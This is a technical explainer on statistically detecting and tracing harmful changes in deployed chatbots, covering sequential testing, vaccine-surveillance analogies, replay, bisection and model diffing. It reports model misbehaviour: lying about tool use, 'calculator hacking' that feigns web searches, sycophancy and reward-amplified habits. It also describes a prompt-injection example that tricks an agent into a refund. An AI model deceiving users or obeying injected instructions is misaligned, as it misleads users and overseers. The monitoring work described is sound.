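If the probability p of a harm is one in a million per message, a million messages will contain one case on average. But the chance of at least one case is only 63%, because some batches of a million contain more than one and others contain none. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 3/p messages, since the chance of no cases in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

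The table applies the rule to a service that handles one billion messages a day, so a 0.1% trial covers one million a day.

| Rate of harm | Messages for a 95% chance of at least one case | Time in a 0.1% trial | Time after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 hours | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 days | 43 minutes |
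| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 300 days | 7 hours |

No company will run a trial for 300 days, so a harm that occurs once in 100 million uses will reach the public before the developer detects it. At full release, this harm happens ten times a day.

By the same rule, if n messages contain no case, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. After one day of the trial with no cases, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below three in a million, but there could still be up to 3,000 harms a day after full release.

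All this assumes that somebody recognises the first case, which is optimistic for a new kind of harm. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under these assumptions, the audit could rule out only behaviours more common than 2.86 in 100,000 replies, nearly seven times the threshold that the rule of three gives. In a service with a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 28,000 times a day.

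### Harms that already have a base rate

Every version of a large chatbot gives some bad advice, so a single case is no evidence against the new version. The developer has to compare rates in two groups. The number of messages needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old version's rate and p₂ is the new version's. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power).

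Suppose the new version doubles a harm from 1 to 2 in 100,000. The first factor is 7.85, the square bracket is almost exactly 3 in 100,000, and the denominator is 1 in 100,000 squared. Each group therefore needs about 2.35 million messages, which takes just under two and a half days if each group gets 0.1% of traffic. By then the old version will have caused about 24 cases and the new one about 47. Chance alone often moves counts of that size by five or more, so a much shorter trial could easily miss the difference.

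Small increases are much harder to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 in 100,000 takes 165 million messages per group. Enlarging the comparison group helps only a little. Even with unlimited data on the old version, the developer would still need about 1.57 million messages from the new one to detect a doubling.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published how often graders found 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT's replies. The table lists five of them, under OpenAI's names, and shows for each how long a side-by-side trial would have needed to run to detect the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

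| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | Replies needed per group | Time at one million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | 11,000 | 15 minutes |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | 92,000 | 2 hours |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 million | 1.7 days |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 million | 2.4 days |
| Violence | 11.4 | 13.7 | 3.7 million | 3.7 days |

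These trials have to run at the same time, because rates drift even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI also edited system prompts.

Testing many kinds of harm also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to run each test at the 0.25% level, which nearly doubles the number of messages needed.

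### Checking the results every hour

The formula holds only if the developer checks the results once, at the end. A team running a canary wants to check every hour so that it can stop early, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the two versions are identical and the team applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, it will get at least one false alarm 19% of the time. With 100 checks the figure is 37%, and a team that kept checking indefinitely would be certain to get one.

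*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated repeated testing in survey experiments. The simulated respondents chose at random, so there was no real effect to detect, and the tests ran after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. Conventional tests raised far too many false alarms, while the false-alarm rate of a test designed for repeated use stayed below 5%. Repeatedly applying a test that is valid only once is a common mistake. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix did this with the tests in the company's canary tool.

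A *sequential test* allows any number of looks at the data, and the simplest kind works like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the new version causes twice as many harms as the old one in a group of the same size. If the versions are equally safe, each new case is equally likely to come from either group. If the gambler is right, each case has a two-thirds chance of coming from the new version. So the gambler's money is multiplied by 4/3 whenever a case comes from the new version and by 2/3 whenever one comes from the old.

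When the versions are equally safe, this is a fair game, because 4/3 and 2/3 average out to 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. The developer can therefore check after every case, raise the alarm at $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 cases from the new version and 7 from the old, the gambler has $18.45. One more case from the new version brings the total to $24.60 and sets off the alarm.

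If the new version doubles a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the alarm goes off after about 1.8 million messages per group on average, though some runs take much longer. If the rate rises tenfold, the alarm goes off after about 130,000 messages, or three hours of the trial. The main benefit of the method is that it stops the trial early when the harm is large.

### The test that vaccine researchers use

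The weakness of the bet is that someone has to choose its size in advance. If the true increase is only 20%, about 55% of cases come from the new version, and a gambler who bet on a doubling slowly loses money. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes this problem in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health insurers use to monitor new vaccines. When researchers monitored a new childhood vaccine, their conclusion depended on whether they had set the test to look for a 20% increase or a doubling.

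Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the project, solved this with the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data. If k of m cases come from the new version and the groups are equal, the test calculates

LLR = k ln(2k/m) + (m − k) ln(2(m − k)/m)

and sets it to zero if the new version has no more than half the cases. For 21 cases against 7, the result is 3.66. The gambler's threshold of $20 corresponds to 3.00 on this scale, but MaxSPRT needs a higher one, because it chooses the best bet after seeing the cases. Researchers calculate the threshold before they start, from the false alarm rate they will accept and the planned length of the surveillance.

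The method found a real problem with MMRV, a vaccine that combines protection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In 2007 researchers began using weekly data to monitor six possible side effects. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports that about 43,000 doses were enough to signal that fever-related seizures were roughly twice as common 7 to 10 days after MMRV as after separate injections at the same visit. CDC's *MMRV Vaccine Safety Studies* gives the rates among one-year-olds as 8.5 per 10,000 children after MMRV and 4.2 per 10,000 after separate injections. At those rates the two-group formula requires about 54,000 children per group, so the signal appeared roughly when expected. In February 2008 the researchers reported it to the government's vaccine advisers, who dropped their preference for the combined vaccine.

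Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus, went into use in the United States in late 1998, before this system was in use. It raised the risk of a dangerous bowel blockage more than twentyfold in the two weeks or so after vaccination. Officials were relying on voluntary reports, which don't show how many children had the vaccine without trouble. According to Davis, more than 500,000 infants received at least one dose before the manufacturer withdrew it. When researchers later ran the new system on the historical data week by week, it detected the problem fairly easily. User complaints about a chatbot likewise don't show how many uses caused no trouble.

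MaxSPRT has done well on known risks. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on insurance records in which it found the documented harm of four drugs out of five and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. It also makes mistakes. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, cite a shingles vaccine for which an early signal suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The increase did not persist as surveillance continued. Rare harms take longer to detect. In the simulations of *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, the system usually detected a rise in fever-related seizures after two months but needed six for a rise in Guillain-Barré syndrome, which it missed 10% of the time.

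Companies use a closely related method for online experiments. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values that remain correct whenever the user decides to look. In a common version, the gambler splits the $1 across bets on increases of many sizes. The game is still fair, so the alarm can stay at $20. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe an Adobe service built on such tests, which they checked on thousands of real experiments, in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

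Lindon and colleagues add a rule for ending a test when nothing is wrong, because a sequential test of a harmless release would otherwise usually run for ever. Their test stops once it can show that any remaining difference is too small to matter, which also gives engineers a maximum length to plan for. It compares the whole spread of results as well as the average, because a release that makes video start very slowly for a few people can leave the average unchanged. The average can also stay the same when a chatbot becomes slightly better for most users and much worse for a few.

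### When a classifier does the counting

The calculations so far assume that the developer can recognise every harmful message. In practice, a classifier (a program that labels messages) does most of the counting, and its mistakes matter more as the harm gets rarer.

Suppose the trial covers one million messages a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it flags 9 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real. If a new version doubles the harm, the daily number of flags rises from about 1,009 to 1,018, but chance alone moves a count of that size by about 30 from day to day. By the two-group formula, the developer needs nearly 200 million messages per group to detect the doubling, more than 80 times as many as with perfect labels.

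A second check on the flagged messages recovers most of the loss. If a stronger model rereads the 1,009 messages, keeps 95% of the real cases and removes 99% of the false ones, about 9 real cases and 10 false ones remain, and the trial needs about 5 million messages per group. The second model has to make different mistakes from the first, or it will keep the same false flags. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5, reasoning at high effort, grade each reply. That is too expensive for every message in a large service but affordable for a sample or flagged messages.

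A change in the classifier's error rate can distort the test more than a constant error rate does. If the new version writes in a style that raises the false flag rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, the classifier produces 200 extra flags a day, and the test raises an alarm about a harm that hasn't changed. Sequential tests don't prevent this, because they correct only for chance. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* therefore corrects for systematic error separately.

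Vaccine researchers were similarly surprised when their first comparison of two whooping cough vaccines suggested that the older one caused fewer seizures, since earlier trials had pointed the other way. Davis thinks the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look worse. Once the researchers controlled for this trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer. An AI developer who retrains a classifier halfway through a trial creates the same problem, unless the new classifier also scores the control group and the older messages.

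### Repeated messages, slow harms and harms nobody counts

Messages from one person are not independent evidence. If each affected user receives five harmful replies, 50 harmful replies come from only 10 people, and the count varies much more by chance than the formula assumes. The developer then needs five times as many messages, or about 11.8 million per group to detect the doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000. A simple remedy is to count affected users or conversations instead of messages, so that one very persistent person can't set off the alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for treating whole interactions as the unit of analysis for the same reason. Counting this way matters even more for agents, since one faulty run may contain hundreds of bad actions.

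Delays in discovering harm make a new version look safer than it is. Suppose each harm is equally likely to come to light on any of the 30 days after the conversation that caused it. Ten days into a trial, only about a sixth of the harm done so far will have surfaced. A developer who compares that count with the old version's complete record will think the new version is about six times safer than it is. Comparing two groups that started on the same day avoids this error, but both will still have few cases to count.

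Researchers in the Vaccine Safety Datalink have waited 12 weeks for records to become complete before analysing them. Gandhi and colleagues found no use of the method for medicines other than vaccines, and suggest this is partly because many drug side effects appear more slowly. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume records won't change after a test has used them. That assumption fails whenever a developer reclassifies old conversations or receives late complaints.

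The worst case is a harm that nobody counts, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, which no launch check tracked. Such a harm isn't necessarily rare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, estimates that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, though that potential doesn't always lead to harm. By the rule of three, a developer would need to read only about 4,000 conversations to be 95% sure of finding one with this potential. The study also notes that people may act on bad guidance and regret it without telling the chatbot, so even a good classifier would miss some of the damage.

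### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Some researchers try to predict rare behaviour before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the chance that each test question would produce a bad answer, rather than recording the result of a single try. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still answer it one time in 10,000, and the questions most likely to produce a bad answer account for much of the risk.

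The highest probability of a bad answer to any one question grows regularly as the number of questions increases. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 produces a bad answer with probability 0.0001, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 0.001. Their natural logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, so a tenfold increase in questions reduces the logarithm's absolute value by a quarter. If the pattern holds, the riskiest question in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.006, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.02. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in a test set and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

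The forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 questions, made from a sample of 900, were that close 86% of the time. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The largest test forecast risk at only about a thousand times the sample size. The forecast questions also came from the same source as the test questions, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

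If a model gives a harmful answer to a question only once in 10,000 tries, measuring that chance by direct sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer. It adjusts the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is on average 5,000 times less likely to write those answers. The estimate is then ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples, the altered model would produce about 250 harmful answers, whereas the original would probably produce none.

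The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has. Angell and colleagues also show that trying each question only once can give false reassurance. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous questions when it picked its most likely answer to each, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries per question. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one question is a poor guide to the probability for its paraphrases.

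Estimating the probability of even rarer events is still experimental. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem for very small models, counting an "event" as the model's top choice being one particular word. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tackled probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Methods that search for an input that triggers the event often find none and return an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily misread as proof of safety. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, so nine steps of one in ten make one in a billion. When over- and underestimates counted equally, it was often more accurate than an older method that tends to overestimate.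 The older method did better when missing a danger counted as much worse than a false alarm, as it usually would for a developer.

In the most realistic test so far, Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from before a model's release, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They ran the simulations they report after the models were out, but fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts cover only banned content, such as hate or violence. For the kinds of banned content whose rate changed that much, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of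 the real ones.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, probably because the simulation didn't reproduce ChatGPT's working conditions closely enough. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, but they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

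The rule of three also applies to replaying old conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. They suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for the bias afterwards, but that works only if the old conversations contain the kind of request that triggers the failure. A new tool or ability may lead people to make requests that no earlier user made.

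## Finding the change that caused the harm

A statistical alarm can show that a new version does more harm than the old one, but the developer still has to find out which change is responsible. Evidence starts to disappear at once, because servers restart, logs expire, and web pages that the assistant read may change. Engineers should begin by copying the exposure records for the period, the manifests they point to, the finished prompts, the saved memories and all tool outputs. They should also keep their notes on what happened separate from their theories about why. During the GPT-4o episode, an OpenAI employee publicly blamed the system message, but that theory turned out to be wrong.

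User complaints can also help trace a harmful change. When users reported in March 2026 that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. The company credits the diagnosis to users who sent reports from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

### Comparing rates between groups

The next step is to count the harmful cases for each configuration identifier and cohort, then divide each count by exposure to get a rate. Dividing one group's rate by another's gives a *rate ratio*, which is 1 when harm is equally common in both groups.

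OpenAI's goblin investigation is a good example, because the harm was trivial and the company published the steps. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to go on the list. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming. Mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found the cluster of "Nerdy" users described earlier. Since 2.5% of responses contained 66.7% of the mentions, the other 97.5% contained 33.3%. The rate ratio is

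(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as a non-Nerdy response, assuming one mention per response. The total number of mentions cancels out of the calculation.

Ratios from small counts are unreliable. If a cases come from one group and b from the other, dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96√(1/a + 1/b)) gives the ends of an approximate 95% interval. With 47 cases against 24 in groups of equal size, the ratio is 1.96 and the interval is 1.2 to 3.2. Searching many groups also produces more false alarms, so the developer should check any suspected change again on a later day's traffic.

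A component's share of harmful cases means little unless it is compared with its share of all uses. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) studied attacks that trick AI agents into unsafe actions. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but this doesn't show that they were the main danger, because they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the benchmark's labelled tasks. Adjusted for attack type, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data couldn't show whether services were more dangerous than local files.

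### Checking for confounding

A *confounder* is something that differs between the groups and also affects the harm. Routers create one whenever they send difficult conversations to a particular model. In this invented example, a router sends a disproportionate share of messages from distressed users to model B.

| Messages | Model A: uses | Model A: harms | Model B: uses | Model B: harms | Rate ratio, B to A |
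|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing distress | 500,000 | 250 | 200,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Other | 9,500,000 | 95 | 800,000 | 8 | 1.0 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 345 | 1,000,000 | 108 | 3.1 |

Model B looks three times as harmful overall, but the two models do equally well on each kind of message. The interval for the overall ratio is 2.5 to 3.9, and a larger sample would only narrow it around the wrong value. Splitting the traffic by topic reveals the mistake. Developers can also split by language, product, time of day and conversation length, but not by a difference they haven't thought of. Splitting would also fail if the router sent every distressed user to model B, because model A would have no such messages to compare.

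The goblin case also had a possible confounder, because people who choose a personality called Nerdy may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across users. That is a good argument against a general trend, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that Nerdy users' own interests explain the goblins.

### Replaying the logged cases

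Replay avoids most confounding by giving different configurations the same conversations. Engineers take the logged conversations in which harm occurred, restore each one up to the harmful answer, and generate that answer again with one component changed. If the harm mostly disappears with the old system prompt but remains with the old weights, the prompt change is the likely cause.

The engineers should first replay the faulty configuration with nothing changed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this check for the method of replaying old conversations with a new model. Simulating a model already in use separates simulation errors from real differences between models. Imperfect simulation caused much of the method's error, especially in its worst forecasts.

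Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on a changing world. To replay coding agents safely, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, giving it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. At first, a program trained to spot the imitations mistook them for real runs only 11.6% of the time. With the extra material, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected if the program were guessing.

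A saved state can also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated agent task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued the run. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and with a 20% rate, 20 did, even though the saved files had identical hashes. The files did not record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 runs matched. Restored copies always agreed with one another and the final scores never differed, so neither comparing copies nor checking final scores would have revealed the fault.

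### Why one replay is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same configuration can give a harmful answer once and a safe one another time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick its top-scoring word. Software engineers have a similar problem with *flaky tests*, which can pass and fail on the same version of a program. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) cites surveys in which developers who often encountered flaky tests were more likely to ignore real failures.

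Suppose a sound configuration gives a harmful answer in 2% of replays and a faulty one in 20%. As with OpenAI's replays of its long-running model, one clean replay is weak evidence that a configuration is sound, because a faulty one would pass it four times out of five. If the engineer runs 50 replays and calls a configuration faulty when at least five answers are harmful, they will miss a faulty configuration about 2% of the time and wrongly flag a sound one about 0.3% of the time. Smaller differences need many more replays. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 per configuration, by the two-group formula given earlier.

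*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well AI models diagnose failed agents, using an unchanged replay as the baseline. The agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. For each of 62 failed runs, a diagnosing model could replace one action. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and the score was the difference in success rate. The best of 13 models raised success by 51.3 percentage points, but there were five failures that no model repaired. The method measures whether a change repairs a run, and Canale and Soulis point out that the best place for a repair need not be the original cause.

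A language model can look for the responsible step by reading the transcript, which takes much less compute than replaying the task, but Shah reports a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and then does so. The refund is the harmful act, but the mistake was the decision to issue it. Shah's method goes back to each step, lets the agent decide again and runs the task forward many times. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so a harmless early step can seem important. The method therefore selects the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. Shah has validated it only on artificial cases with a known answer.

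### Searching a list of changes

When many changes went live between a sound version and a faulty one, engineers can find the one that caused the harm by *bisection*. Suppose there were 16 changes and the 11th caused the harm. The engineers test the version that contains the first eight and find it sound, so the fault lies in changes 9 to 16. The version with 12 changes is faulty, the one with 10 is sound, and the one with 11 is faulty, so change 11 caused the harm. Each round halves the list, so 16 changes need four rounds and 1,000 need ten. At 50 replays a round, four rounds take 200 replays, and the chance of misjudging any of the four versions is at most about 7% under the rule above.

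Recent changes are the most likely cause. *BISCEPTER* (2026) examined three large software systems and found that the latest 0.69% of changes had introduced half of the bugs. A tool that used such patterns to choose which version to test next needed about a quarter fewer rounds than ordinary bisection. AI developers may not see the same pattern, since a fault in training can stay hidden for months.

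Bisection assumes that there is one fault and that every version after it shows the fault. Neither was true of Claude Code in spring 2026. Its faults overlapped, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed Claude's reasoning hid the caching bug in most command-line sessions, even on the public version. Anyone bisecting from complaints that Claude seemed worse could have mistaken a faulty version for a sound one. Splitting the complaints by configuration first lets engineers search for one fault at a time.

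Bisection can also miss part of the cause when changes cause harm only in combination, as OpenAI suspected of the changes in GPT-4o. Suppose the harm needs both change 5 and change 11. Bisecting in order of release finds only change 11. If the team removes it and leaves change 5 in place, a later change could trigger the harm again. If all 16 changes went live at once, engineers may instead test each half of the list separately on top of the old version. Neither half causes the harm, because neither contains both changes, and the search stops. Engineers can continue it by keeping the second half switched on while bisecting the first, which finds change 5 in three more tests. Doing the reverse finds change 11 in another three, for eight tests in all.

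The invented replay results below show a similar pair, new weights and a new prompt.

| Weights | System prompt | Harmful replays |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2% |
| New | Old | 3% |
| Old | New | 3% |
| New | New | 20% |

Adding either the new weights or the new prompt to the old configuration raises the rate by one percentage point. Removing either from the new configuration cuts it by 17 points, which would attribute 34 points to the two changes when the total rise is 18. The *Shapley value*, which Shah uses to divide blame between an agent's steps, averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could have been made. The new weights add one point if they come first and 17 if they come second, an average of nine, and the new prompt also gets nine. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, so engineers usually estimate the averages from a random sample of orders.

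Engineers usually find the cause faster if they start with *ablation*, which means removing one piece at a time from the faulty configuration. Anthropic used it to find a line in Claude Code's prompt that hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic removed lines from the finished prompt, so the other changes stayed in place and the combined effect could show up. Engadget reports that xAI also used ablation after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI blamed, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post that Grok was answering. Ablation misses the cause when either of two lines is enough to cause the harm, because removing one changes nothing. Engineers then have to try adding each line to the old prompt.

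### Withdrawing and reintroducing a medicine

Doctors who suspect a medicine of harming a patient can stop it and see whether the problem goes away, which is called *dechallenge*. Giving the medicine again to see whether the problem returns is called *rechallenge*. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks a positive rechallenge among the strongest evidence that a drug caused a reaction. Dechallenge is weaker evidence because some illnesses come and go by themselves, and it is uninformative if the patient also received a treatment for the reaction. On the World Health Organization's scale, reproduced in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, a rating of "certain" requires a satisfactory rechallenge where one is necessary, while "probable" doesn't require one.

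Positive rechallenges, in which a reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, are rare. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* covers about 3,500 Asian reports of skin reactions. The reaction eased after withdrawal in 52.1% of them and came back after reintroduction in 0.3%, or ten reports. Giving the drug again can also harm the patient again.

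An AI developer can do the same test offline, where no user sees the answers. Engineers replay the logged cases with the suspected change, without it, with it again and without it again. If 10, 1, 9 and 1 of the 50 answers in each run are harmful, the change very probably causes the harm in those cases. Live traffic gives weaker evidence. OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt and began the rollback the next day, so an improvement could have come from either, as when a patient gets an extra treatment during a dechallenge.

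Leftover effects from an earlier exposure can also distort the test. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression returned when doctors raised the dose again after a two-week break. The drug takes about a week to fall by half, so roughly a quarter was still in the body, and the report presents the rechallenge as supportive but not conclusive. Saved memories and earlier replies can carry over in the same way. If a faulty configuration wrote some of them, engineers should replay the case both with and without them, or a sound configuration may look faulty.

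### Following the goblins into training

If replay traces the harm to the weights, the engineers have to look into how the developer trained them. OpenAI's investigators found a lead in their GPT-5.4 logs, because the Nerdy prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. The prompt could explain some of the mentions of creatures, but the company suspected that training was amplifying them.

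The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that didn't. Because the tasks were the same, a taste for fantasy games among Nerdy users could not explain any difference. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been about half. This is still a correlation, because answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Deleting only the creature words and scoring the answers again would have shown whether the words themselves raised the scores.

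OpenAI still had to explain the goblins in ordinary answers, since it had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. It tracked mentions through training with and without the prompt and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. When this happens, the ratio between the two rates can hide the increase. If mentions rose from 0.8 to 8 per 100 answers with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.1 without it, the ratio would be 80 before and after, even though ordinary answers would mention goblins ten times as often. Developers should therefore compare each group with its own past as well as with other groups, because a behaviour concentrated in one group may also occur in others.

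OpenAI also described how such a habit could reinforce itself. Training rewards some playful answers that contain the word, the model writes the word more often, and developers then use its answers as examples for further training. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

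Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March reduced mentions of goblins and other creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out examples with creature words. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The evidence that the Nerdy reward started the habit is good but indirect. The most direct test would be to train the same model again without that reward, which is expensive for a large model.

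Researchers have traced a learned behaviour to specific training answers on a small scale. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, first with a few examples and then with bonus rewards. Retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference.

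Retraining once for every suspected change would take too much compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. One of these, *training-data attribution*, scores each training example by how closely its effect on the weights matches the behaviour in question. In Nautiyal's main experiment, the scores found the examples responsible at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking the training steps by how much they changed the weights, ignoring the behaviour, did about as well. Scores for individual answers also changed from run to run. For now, these scores are at best a way to choose what to remove before retraining.

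### Comparing two versions from the inside

Replay and data searches only work for a known behaviour. *Model diffing* compares the two versions of a model to find what changed, including changes nobody suspected. Many of these methods use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to flattery and another to French. Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the internals of language models, describes the *crosscoder*, which learns one set of features for both models together. A feature that is strong in the new model and weak in the old one is a possible cause of the harm.

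A feature may look new only because researchers gave the new model new data, not because the model itself changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes separating these causes by training the autoencoder in stages, first on the old model with new data, then on the new model with old data, and finally on the new model with new data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the change in the model.

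*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) tested a crosscoder that prioritises features that differ between the models. In ten small models with a known change, such as training on false facts, it isolated the internal features that caused the new behaviour, and the researchers could use them to reduce that behaviour. The method outperformed others built on sparse autoencoders and matched a simpler method that doesn't use them.

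A developer may not need to look inside the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next word. These probabilities can reveal what fine-tuning changed, even on text unrelated to it. The method found hidden training goals in harder cases where an earlier method had failed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe in plain words how the versions differed. This did about as well as a sparse-autoencoder method and usually picked up broader differences in behaviour.

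A commercial update probably changes far more at once than the narrow fine-tuning in most of these tests, so a comparison will also reveal many harmless differences. Each suspected difference still needs a replay test to establish whether it causes the harm.

### Tracing a fault through a model's lineage

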